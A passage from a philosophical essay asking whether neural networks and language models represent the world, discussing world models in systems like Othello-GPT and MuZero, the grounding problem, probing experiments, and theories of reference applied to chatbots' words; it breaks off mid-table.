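But there has to be a limit to how faulty the map can be. If we scrambled all four states, distances would match only by luck, and the network's successes would need another explanation. A faulty map explains a system's behaviour if the system does well where the map is right and badly where it is wrong. A taxi network with a good map of most of Manhattan and a few imaginary streets should get lost near the imaginary streets. If its failures have nothing to do with where the map is wrong, the map is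 only the researchers' summary of its behaviour.

The taxi study can't settle this, because it reconstructed the map from the routes the networks proposed, not from their activations. The networks might contain a decent map but use it unreliably. They might also contain many small, unconnected maps, much as a visitor might know the streets around each subway station but not how the neighbourhoods connect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for "local" world models, which work only for part of a domain, and suspect that these are the best we can hope for in general-purpose systems. To find out which is true of the taxi networks, researchers would have to locate the encoded streets, correct one, and see whether the routes improve.

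The orbit experiment shows a different kind of gap. Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them with a force, and Kepler's description still represented the planets. A network might likewise represent positions and speeds without representing forces. This gap will matter for questions that depend on the force, such as what would happen if the sun were heavier.

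### Running the model offline

Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that sorts models by the questions we can use them to answer. A look-up table contains only the answers somebody stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that too. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the sun gained mass.

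Othello-GPT's representation of the board is somewhere in the lower half of this scale. The network updates it after each move and uses it to choose the next one, but Millière and Buckner find no evidence that the network plays out several possible futures and compares them. Many cognitive scientists would reserve "world model" for something a system can use to run such simulations. That is a reasonable requirement for a planner, but it seems too strict for representations in general, since a driver can know that a bridge is out without imagining anything.

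Some artificial systems do meet the demand, because their engineers built them to. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without a built-in simulator of their rules. It chooses an action as follows:

1. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of activations.
2. A second network, the learned dynamics, takes that state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
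3. A third network estimates how much reward will follow from any hidden state, and which actions look promising there.
4. The program applies the second and third networks over and over, building a tree of imagined futures and exploring the promising branches further.
5. It takes the action that did best in the search, observes what really happens, and starts again.

Suppose turning left brings no immediate reward but leads to a state with an estimated value of 10, while turning right brings an immediate reward of 2 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 3. If later rewards count for nine-tenths as much, left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the program turns left. During training, it compares such predictions with what happened after the actions it actually took, and adjusts all three networks to reduce the difference.

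This is structural correspondence again, with "leads to" in place of distance. If *m* maps hidden states to situations, *d* is the learned dynamics and *next* is what the world does, the model is accurate when:

*m(d(s, a)) = next(m(s), a)*

The hidden state MuZero computes for an imagined action should stand for the situation that action would produce in reality. The search consumes the hidden states and fails when they are misleading, so Millikan's theory applies more easily here than to most networks. But the theory may not assign the content we expect, because MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and promising actions, not to reconstruct the board. Two positions that look different but play out alike could share one hidden state, and that state might represent something closer to "winning from here" than to any arrangement of pieces.

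Dreamer, a series of systems developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns to reconstruct the images it receives, which ties its hidden states more closely to the scene. It uses sequences generated by its model to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then follows that policy without a search. A version published in *Nature* in 2025 learned without human examples to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps. Dreamer 4, from the same year, learned to do so from recordings alone, training its policy entirely inside its model.

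### Models that predict video

Other systems learn to predict video on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene that a user can walk around in, producing each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) predicts activations instead of pixels, and researchers have used a version of it to plan the movements of a robot arm. The system predicts the results of several movements and picks the one whose predicted result best matches a picture of the goal.

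Video differs from lists of moves in two ways. The data come from cameras, so the states that help a network predict can be about visible objects directly, without words in between. Objects in the scene also persist when the camera turns away. If a user of an interactive video model paints a wall, looks elsewhere and looks back, the paint should still be there, and the network can get this right only if it keeps some record of what is out of view.

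Engineers call these whole systems "world models" because of what they do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that such a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model in their sense. It might produce convincing frames even if no simple probe could read the objects' positions from its internal states. We can't tell from convincing video whether the network has such states, just as researchers couldn't tell from legal moves whether Othello-GPT had them.

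### Must a capable agent have a world model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem which they took to show that the simplest good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the theorem inspiring but doubt that real networks satisfy its premises. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more relevant result in 2025. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

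The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 80% of attempts, and the agent must choose one of two goals: that the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 attempts, or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" if *k* is 60 and "at most *k*" if *k* is 95. As we raise *k*, its choice switches at about 80, which reveals the probability that the door opens. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a complete model of the environment, which becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often.

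The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. Above all, it assumes that the agent's success rate is close to the best possible for every goal in the range, including odd ones like the bets on the door. No existing agent is known to be that general. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues show that such an agent's choices need not reveal a model.

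Even where the theorem's assumptions hold, the result concerns only what an observer can work out from the agent's choices. Dennett could accept that as enough, since the model would be a real pattern in the agent's behaviour. Fodor, or anyone who requires an exploited correspondence, would still require internal states that mirror the environment and guide the agent's actions. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without having any such states.

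Such a table is impractical. With only 10 simple goals, there are 10¹⁰ sequences of 10 goals, and the table would need entries for each sequence in every state. A real agent that could carry out all these sequences would have to store something more compact, and a model of how its actions change the world is an obvious candidate. That is a good reason to look for such a model inside capable agents, with the same probes and edits that researchers used to find the board in Othello-GPT.

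## Can a system trained only on text represent anything besides text?

A list of Othello moves determines where every disc is, so Othello-GPT could compute the board position from text alone. Ordinary writing determines much less about what it describes. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about a learner that learns only from ordinary messages. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and answers A itself, sending whatever B would probably have sent.

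If A mentions coconuts, the octopus can send a sensible reply. But it has never encountered a coconut, and nothing it has heard would let it connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller conclude that neither the octopus nor a language model trained only on text understands the messages it sends.

Their claim is about what the octopus could learn, not how well it could perform. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus receives only the expressions, so in their view it could never learn what the messages mean by eavesdropping. As Williams points out, this is strictly a claim about understanding English. Whether the octopus has an internal state about coconuts is a different question, since a frog can have a state about food without knowing any language. But a similar worry arises, because the octopus's states seem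 to be about the signal "coconut" rather than the fruit.

### Five things "grounding" can mean

Philosophers and engineers call the missing connection *grounding*. In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters and never to a thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks the vector grounding problem, because networks compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, where older programs used symbols. Their paper, which appeared in its final form in 2026, separates five senses of the word:

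| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects a state for "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The same system's representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

The last four senses all connect one representation to another. If the word "dog" is about dogs because it goes with a mental picture of a dog, we still have to ask what makes the picture about dogs. The same question arises for database entries and for what other speakers mean. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that the relations between words don't explain how any word connects with something outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning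 may consist entirely in the inferences they permit, but "and" doesn't stand for a thing.

So the question about text-trained models is about reference. The other four senses can still matter, since a stored picture might help a system keep track of dogs, but none of them is enough without some further connection to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for that connection. A state must carry information about a thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies, but they don't claim that the models therefore understand anything.

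### What text carries about the world

The first condition is easier to meet. People write about what they have seen and done, and their text carries traces of it. Even word order can reflect events, as when Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" lists his actions in the order he performed them. A network trained on such text is at the end of a long causal chain that runs from things in the world through the people who write about them. *Understanding AI* (2024) likewise describes the models' grounding as indirect, because it depends on human speakers who have direct contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with enriched uranium, which most people can think about without ever having been near it.

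Williams objects that we often talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This is a good objection to treating a text-trained model as a coconut detector, but it is weaker if the information concerns lasting facts. Most sentences about coconuts reveal nothing about the writer's surroundings, but thousands of them together make it very probable that coconuts grow on palms.

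Someone who learns about uranium from a book has handled other metals, whereas a model trained only on text learns about everything from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence on text a substantial difference from the biological case, though they don't think it prevents reference.

### Training for accuracy

The second condition is harder to meet, and their main argument for it concerns post-training. Suppose engineers put thousands of factual questions to a chatbot, collect two answers to each, and ask human judges to pick the more accurate one. A common method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss for each pair:

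*loss = −ln σ(β[ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) − ln(P(l)/P₀(l))])*

Here *w* is the answer that won and *l* is the one that lost. P is the model's current probability for an answer, and P₀ is its probability before this training. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the question was about the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" beat "Sydney". At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the loss falls to about 0.22.

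Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such training favours internal states because they carry information that leads to accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on Australia, not on patterns in text, so these states acquire the function of tracking facts about Australia. A model can have states with this function and still invent some of its answers. We can say that the invented answers result from misrepresentation only if the states have this function.

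Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that post-training, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content, since language models could already do impressive things after pretraining alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. They have also observed that post-training has become more central to what models can do, which makes "marginal" a less accurate description than it used to be.

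Grindrod's objection can take another form, though. If a state carried information about capitals before post-training, and post-training hardly changed it, why should its content switch from words to cities? A defender of historical functions can reply that feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and acquired a second function when selection began to keep them for a second reason. But selection did act on feathers, whereas some of a model's states may play no part in the answers that judges compare. The argument therefore supports content about the world only for the states that post-training strengthened or preserved, and researchers would have to find out which those are.

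### The more cautious claim about pretraining

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. People can report in many ways that a bridge is out. A network could store a likely continuation for each wording, or it could use one internal state for all of them and work out the continuations from that state. The second method needs much less storage, and training should favour it when the network can't memorise everything. A state could then acquire the function of tracking the bridge because tracking it was an efficient way to predict text.

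Othello-GPT is their best example, and they acknowledge that it is a special case. Othello has fixed rules and a fixed set of squares, while most text is about things without such clear boundaries. They therefore limit the claim to domains where predicting text gives the right sort of feedback.

They accept an odd consequence, a variant of the earlier case of two networks with the same weights. One model could go through both pretraining and post-training, while another happened to reach the same weights through pretraining alone. Any state that gets its content from post-training in the first model would lack that content in the second.

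### Whose contact with the world?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin raised the main worry about pretraining in "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021). If a system's task is to predict text, its states seem able to acquire only functions that concern text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this is the crucial issue, but answer that predicting the next token is only the model's immediate function and may serve a further one, much as a heart contracts to move blood. But the further function has to come from something in the model's history. If a false sentence is the most likely continuation, pretraining rewards the model for predicting it. Butlin's objection therefore seems correct unless the model predicts such sentences by first keeping track of the truth.

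*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the worry to post-training. It concludes that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that post-training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers. The paper therefore agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training changes what the states represent, but does not agree that they come to represent the world.

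In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) objects that a chatbot borrows its link to the world from the people who rate its answers. When a frog's visual system misfires, that same frog goes hungry. A chatbot's raters have had contact with the world, but training adjusts the chatbot, a separate system, until its text satisfies them. Cojocariu thinks theories like Millikan's work for frogs because the same animal both represents flies and needs them.

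Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would die. The model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world, not the world itself. He adds that a frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas once a model is trained, nothing that happens to a fire changes what it has learned about fire.

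The Mars example shows that the model is out of date, which is weak evidence against content, because a state can be out of date and still have content. The driver in the first section, who had also learned about the bridge from text, still believed it was out after a crew had repaired it. If a belief had to change whenever its object did, she could never have been wrong. The point about borrowing is stronger. The driver had seen bridges and roads before she read the sign, and Cojocariu holds that words can refer only for someone who already has such experiences to connect them with.

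### What does rewarding "Canberra" select for?

When the judge prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", training might be selecting for at least three things: the fact that Canberra is the capital, the judge's belief that it is, or the wording. The formula for the loss doesn't help us choose, since all it contains is two pieces of text and a record of which one won. (Capitals are a slightly awkward example, because a city is a capital only if a government treats it as one. But the judge's belief doesn't make it one.)

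We can test whether wording explains the rewards by varying it. If judges also reward "It's Canberra, not Sydney" and the same answer in French, but reject "Canberra" as the name of Australia's largest city, then no particular string of words explains their choices. Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain them either. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the judges are rewarding the less common pairing. Their choices could still fit a more complicated pattern in text, such as people usually writing "Canberra" when they discuss which city is the capital. To rule this out, we would need questions that judges answer by checking the world, and on which most existing text is wrong.

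It is harder to separate the judges' beliefs from the facts. Suppose the judges are right about 950 of 1,000 questions. They will approve 950 answers from a model that always gives the true answer, and all 1,000 from a model that always gives the answer they believe. The reward follows belief where belief and fact differ, which supports the ICML paper. Shea's requirement that a state's relation to its object directly explain success also supports the paper, since tracking the capital earns a reward only because the judges have true beliefs about the capital.

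Whether the model can learn to track the judges' beliefs depends on whether the questions predict their 50 mistakes. If the mistakes are random slips, the best the model can do is give the true answer, so training could not have favoured tracking belief over tracking fact. The facts would also explain why judges who had never met agreed on the other 950 questions. If the mistakes are popular misconceptions, the model can learn them, and the states it uses for those questions track what people believe.

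The answer probably depends on how the engineers ran the training. If they accepted whatever the judges believed, it is reasonable to say they selected for the judges' belief. If they made the judges check an atlas and threw out judgments that conflicted with it, it is much more plausible that they selected for the fact, with belief as the means by which it affected the reward. The choice resembles the one between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as the content of the frog's state, and theorists who disagree about the frog will probably disagree about the Canberra case too.

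A schoolchild rewarded for matching her teacher's beliefs about capitals still learns about Australia, not about her teacher, so a reward that depends on someone's beliefs doesn't rule out content about the facts. But the child has lived in a town, and perhaps that is how she can think about cities at all. If Cojocariu is right, a language model lacks exactly this background, whereas if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the indirect information in text is an adequate substitute.

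*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) goes further, arguing that because people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, nothing guarantees that a model keeps any representational relation with the world. Engineers could indeed reward a model every time it named Sydney as the capital of Australia. But someone who had learned geography only from forged atlases would give the same answer, and we would say she was wrong about Australia. The possibility of deception shows that a model's link to the facts is fragile, not that the link doesn't exist.

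Some rewards don't depend on a judge's beliefs. Engineers also train models to write programs, rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests. People write the tests, but whether a program passes depends on what it does when it runs. So if a state helps a model write working code, there is less reason to say that training selected it for tracking anyone's opinion.

### Colours, places and dates

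Researchers have also looked inside models trained on text for evidence that they represent the world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system that gives every colour a position in three dimensions. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. According to Williams, the match was modest but statistically significant, and none of the models had ever received an image.

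In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar with places and dates, using models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. They trained linear probes on the models' activations for the names of landmarks and events, and could read off roughly where a landmark was and when an event took place. The activations for events tended to be ordered by date along one direction.

These results are evidence of a structural correspondence between language models' activations and the world, though they became well known as evidence that the models contain maps of the world. Such a correspondence is not enough for representation unless the system exploits it. Williams adds that text has its own structure. People presumably use "turquoise" in many of the same contexts as "blue" because the colours are similar, so a model might exploit a correspondence between its activations and the use of colour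 words, and match the colours themselves only as a side effect.

Later experiments looked at what the models use. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) gave a model an example about France and Paris, then asked it to name the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, which shifted its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector elsewhere, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right capital higher in the model's ranking of possible answers. Still, the model seems to use a relation among its activations that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

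Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then shifted the activations for a city. Shifting them away from the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at identifying its country. Shifting them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already performing about as well as they could.

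### Success at a task about text

Williams tests whether a model exploits its correspondence with real places by asking whether a better correspondence makes the model more successful. This brings back Bender and Koller's worry, because a model that only receives and produces text also seems to succeed only by producing the right text.

Williams answers that we can describe the same behaviour as different tasks, each with its own standard of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would name the wrong capital but correctly predict what people write. To find out which task the model has, Williams looks at what stabilised its behaviour, as Shea does for animals. Pretraining favoured probable words. In post-training, people rejected some answers because they were false, so producing true answers can become part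 of the model's task even though the answers are text.

A pretrained model might also use facts about the world as a step towards predicting text. Suppose it has to name a country's capital in the voice of someone who is bad at geography. It could start from the true capital and then choose a plausible mistake. But it could equally rely on statistics about how such people write, and we couldn't tell from its output which it had done.

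By this standard, the experiment on places has two gaps. Both models had only been pretrained, so Chen and colleagues should have measured success by how probable an answer was in text, but they checked it against a real map. They also didn't test the rival explanation. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match how often their names occur together. Australia and Nigeria would be useful examples because their names probably appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. If the first adjustment improves the model's performance more than the second, the model is using the real relation.

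An improvement would mean more probable answers for a pretrained model and more true answers for a chatbot trained for accuracy. This experiment is better than showing again that a probe can read a map, because it tests whether the model represents the world or the text. But it can't fully separate the facts from the judges' beliefs. If all the judges knew that Canberra was the capital, a model that tracked their beliefs would respond to both adjustments just as a model that tracked the fact would.

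### Do cameras and bodies help?

Adding a camera to a text-only system would not necessarily enable it to connect words with things in the world. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment can see and touch its surroundings, but it still can't connect the telegraph signals it intercepts with coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021, was trained on a large collection of images and captions to match each caption to its image. Its state for the word "dog" is close to its state for a picture of a dog, which gives it some sensorimotor grounding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that rewarding correct matches gave any state the function of tracking dogs. This seems a little strict, since they accept indirect links for text. If recognising dogs was the most efficient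 way to match thousands of captions, their own argument about pretraining should apply to CLIP too.

Connecting a language model to a robot can also leave what the model represents unchanged. In SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, someone could tell a robot that they had spilled a drink. A language model broke the request into steps, such as finding a sponge and bringing it, and a separate program controlled the movements. The engineers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason why attaching a robot would make the model's state for "sponge" be about sponges if it wasn't already.

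Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is different when engineers train one model on images, language and action together. Engineers made RT-2 and OpenVLA by training models that could already handle text and images to produce robot movements. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, also learn from the positions of the robot's joints and from recorded sequences of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a certain result in the world.

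This depends on how the robot learns. Much of the training for such models is copying movements that people have recorded. The loss measures how closely the model's movement matches the recorded one, not whether the cup ends up on the shelf. The recordings mostly show successful movements, just as judges mostly prefer true answers, so Cojocariu could say that the robot has contact with the cup only through the person who made the recording. This objection doesn't apply when a robot learns by trial and error and the reward depends on where the cup is.

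Cojocariu would still object, because he thinks a learner must have a series of encounters in which something is at stake for it. If a system learns from huge batches of examples at once, he thinks a camera only gives it more data. A robot that learned from its own successes and failures would come closer to having such encounters, although dropping a cup does it no obvious harm. Whether this prevents the robot from representing the world depends on whether a system must have needs for its internal states to have content. Dretske's examples suggested that it must, but Shea denied this.

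Even the best robot training would give content to only some of a model's states. Success at moving cups can select for states about cups, shelves and distances. But the content of the state that produces the answer "Canberra" would still depend on text and on the people who judged the answers.

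## Do a language model's words mean anything?

A parrot, a printed guidebook and a tour guide can all produce the word "Paris". The guide is talking about a city, but the parrot presumably isn't, since it has only learned to make a sound. The guidebook's "Paris" refers to the city as surely as the guide's does, even though the book has no internal states that are about anything. So a chatbot's sentences could mean something even if none of its activations represents the world. Most philosophers who write about this ask only whether the chatbot's words refer to things, and leave open whether the chatbot itself refers to anything, as a speaker does.

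### Theories of words and theories of states

Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that philosophers have tested language models against theories of mental content when they should have used theories of linguistic meaning. Theories of mental content, such as Dretske's or Fodor's, explain how an internal state comes to be about something, while theories of linguistic meaning explain how a word gets its meaning and what it takes to use the word with that meaning.

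Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model's states any content about the world. Suppose engineers trained a model on text in an elaborate invented language whose words stood for nothing. It would probably predict the next word about as well as a model trained on English, so success at prediction doesn't require a connection with the world. But the two models' outputs would still differ in meaning, because English words already had meanings before any model was trained on them.

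Grindrod thinks this reliance on an existing system is typical of language. A child who learns the word "Paris" doesn't have to connect it with the city from scratch, because other people have already done so. Grindrod denies that he is just trying out theories until one gives a favourable answer. He says people wonder whether chatbots mean anything because chatbots are so good with language, and theories of linguistic meaning explain what using a language involves.

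These theories might still make meaning depend on minds. Paul Grice held that words ultimately get their meanings from what speakers intend. But as the philosopher Emma Borg has pointed out, intentions could explain how a convention began even if people who follow it later don't need those intentions. People presumably chose which side of the road to drive on, but a driver can keep to that side out of habit.

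### Producers and consumers of names

Grindrod first applies an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans described a naming practice as a body of information that a community associates with a name. Some members of the community, the producers, know the bearer of the name, can recognise it, and add what they learn about it. Others, the consumers, only pick up information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to talk about him. Even if some of our beliefs about him are false, the name still refers to the man its producers knew, not to whoever best fits those beliefs.

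Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have absorbed the right information, he cites tests in which models classify the names in a sentence. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", a model should label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. Early models such as BERT and GPT-2 did fairly well at this without special training. But labelling "Barbara" as a person's name requires no information about a particular Barbara. A chatbot's ability to answer many different questions about Aristotle, and to rephrase its answers on request, is better evidence.

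On this middle position, models use words meaningfully but depend on people who have dealt with the things themselves. Speakers without that direct contact can still affect how a name is used. A historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle changes how people use his name without having met him, and a widely used chatbot could do the same.

Evans also thought a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many people share a name. Grindrod drops this condition. He mentions a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later events can settle which bearer of a name someone referred to. If a chatbot mentions "Tom Jones" and goes on to discuss Henry Fielding's novel, it was referring to the novel's hero and not the singer. The proposal is less helpful if the conversation stops after the name. A human speaker's intention would still settle the reference in that case.

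### Words that survive because they are useful

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory that words survive because using them benefits speakers and hearers. On this theory, a particular use of a word has its usual meaning if that benefit helps explain why it was produced. If an ant crawling on a beach traces the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the benefit doesn't help explain the pattern, which is a coincidence. But people have written "bridge" where it helped them tell others about bridges, and training makes a model sensitive to those circumstances. The word's usefulness therefore helps explain why the model produces it.

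Grindrod contrasts this with a bigram model, a program that chooses each word based only on the one before. He thinks the usefulness of words can't explain the model's output, because the model learns too little about why people use them. The contrast may be less sharp than he suggests. A bigram model writes "bridge" after "the" because people often wrote it there, and they wrote it because the word was useful. It seems better to say that the model's individual words keep their meanings but its sentences are mostly accidental.

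### Luke and the chain of speakers

A third approach starts from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke suggested that someone gives a thing a name, others learn the name from that person, and they pass it on, eventually to speakers who have never encountered the thing. *Making AI Intelligible* emphasises that this chain of speakers is outside the speaker's mind and may have begun before she was born.

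*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) illustrates this with a student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it falsely says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

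Now suppose a language model trains on the same sentence and repeats it. Like the octopus that tapped the islanders' cable, the model has only strings of symbols to learn from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories that can connect them to things, even if the model has no access to those histories. Luke couldn't have worked out who Peano was from his sentence either.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes by thought. If Izzy learned to chat normally and wrote to us about Peano, most people would probably accept that he meant Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a person, and we naturally assume he has intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's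 words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

### Does passing on a name take an intention?

Kripke added the condition that someone who learns a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he learned it from. Without this condition, his account would get some cases wrong. If you hear of Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, a causal chain connects the emperor to your use of the name, but you are talking about the aardvark.

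In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues against Mandelkern and Linzen that if every link in the chain that passes on a word's reference requires an intention to keep that reference, a model without intentions can't be a link. Philosophers have answered this argument in several ways.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention needed to refer could be very slight. Young children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities, so at most they have an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even that intention.

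Steffen Koch argues in "Babbling Stochastic Parrots?" (2025) that a language model's words keep the reference they had in its training texts because engineers design the model to use words as those texts did. In his account, this design does what intentions do in people. "Does ChatGPT refer with Names?" objects that the texts serve only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books argue. The comparison underestimates what training responds to, because the count of "and" has little to do with what the philosophers were writing about, while what people write around "Canberra" depends heavily on which city they are using the name for. The paper also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence because ChatGPT doesn't observe its own training.

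Jessica Pepp replies that a name can refer without any such intention. An example in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes this plausible. A man overhears a conversation about Botticelli, takes Botticelli to be a kind of pasta and later forgets the conversation. If he then wonders what shape Botticelli comes in, he is wondering about the painter. It is hard to believe that his thought is about the painter because of an intention about people he no longer remembers.

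Anyone who takes this view still has to explain the aardvark. A natural explanation is that giving a name a new use takes an intention, but continuing an old use doesn't. If so, a lack of intentions doesn't stop a model from referring to Napoleon when it continues everyone else's use of the name. This seems the most promising reply to Ostertag, although it doesn't cover names that a model makes up.

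Borg appeals instead to deference to the community. In Hilary Putnam's example, many people can't tell elms from beeches, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches because they leave it to experts to say which trees are beeches. If deferring means having a certain attitude, we again have to ask what attitudes a model has. But if it only means that other people's usage controls one's own, pretraining makes a model very deferential, since using "beech" differently from everyone else would increase its loss.

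Ostertag has another objection, which doesn't depend on intentions. A word's history is supposed to explain what it refers to. But wherever there has been water there has also been oxygen, so the history of "water" doesn't explain why the word refers to one and not the other. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because they use "water" for purer or less pure substances depending on the experiment.

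This is a good objection to the claim that history alone creates reference, but it is less damaging to the claim that a model can inherit reference. Perhaps the people who first used "water" needed something besides history to single out the liquid, such as what they intended or what they used it for. After that, later users might only have had to continue their usage.

### A library that writes new sentences

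In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like printing. They call their version bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and the text they produce gets all its meaning from text that people wrote. Similarly, if a page of a biography blows into a broken photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

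But models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these sentences could inherit their meaning, Lederman and Mahowald compare two simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a library. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program ever produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because its words would be in that order only by chance. The other program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name in it. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

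A language model needs to preserve more than the grammar of its training text, since a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it also preserves intelligibility, meaning that someone who knew the language could understand the result. A model writes intelligible text if it was trained on intelligible text, and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit from the training data both the meanings of its words and what makes them intelligible together. This account doesn't require the model to belong to a community of speakers or to get its facts right.

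### Who is Marion Starlight?

Lederman and Mahowald then describe a difficulty for this account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them without revealing their identity. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died after the fall of the Committee of Public Safety's leaders in 1794. This sounds like Maximilien Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

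A bibliotechnist could look for some other human intention that gives the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a problem for each:

| Whose intentions? | Problem |
|---|---|
| The people who rated answers in post-training | A model without post-training could probably do the task well enough |
| The engineers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
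| The user | A random generator might happen to produce the same prompt |
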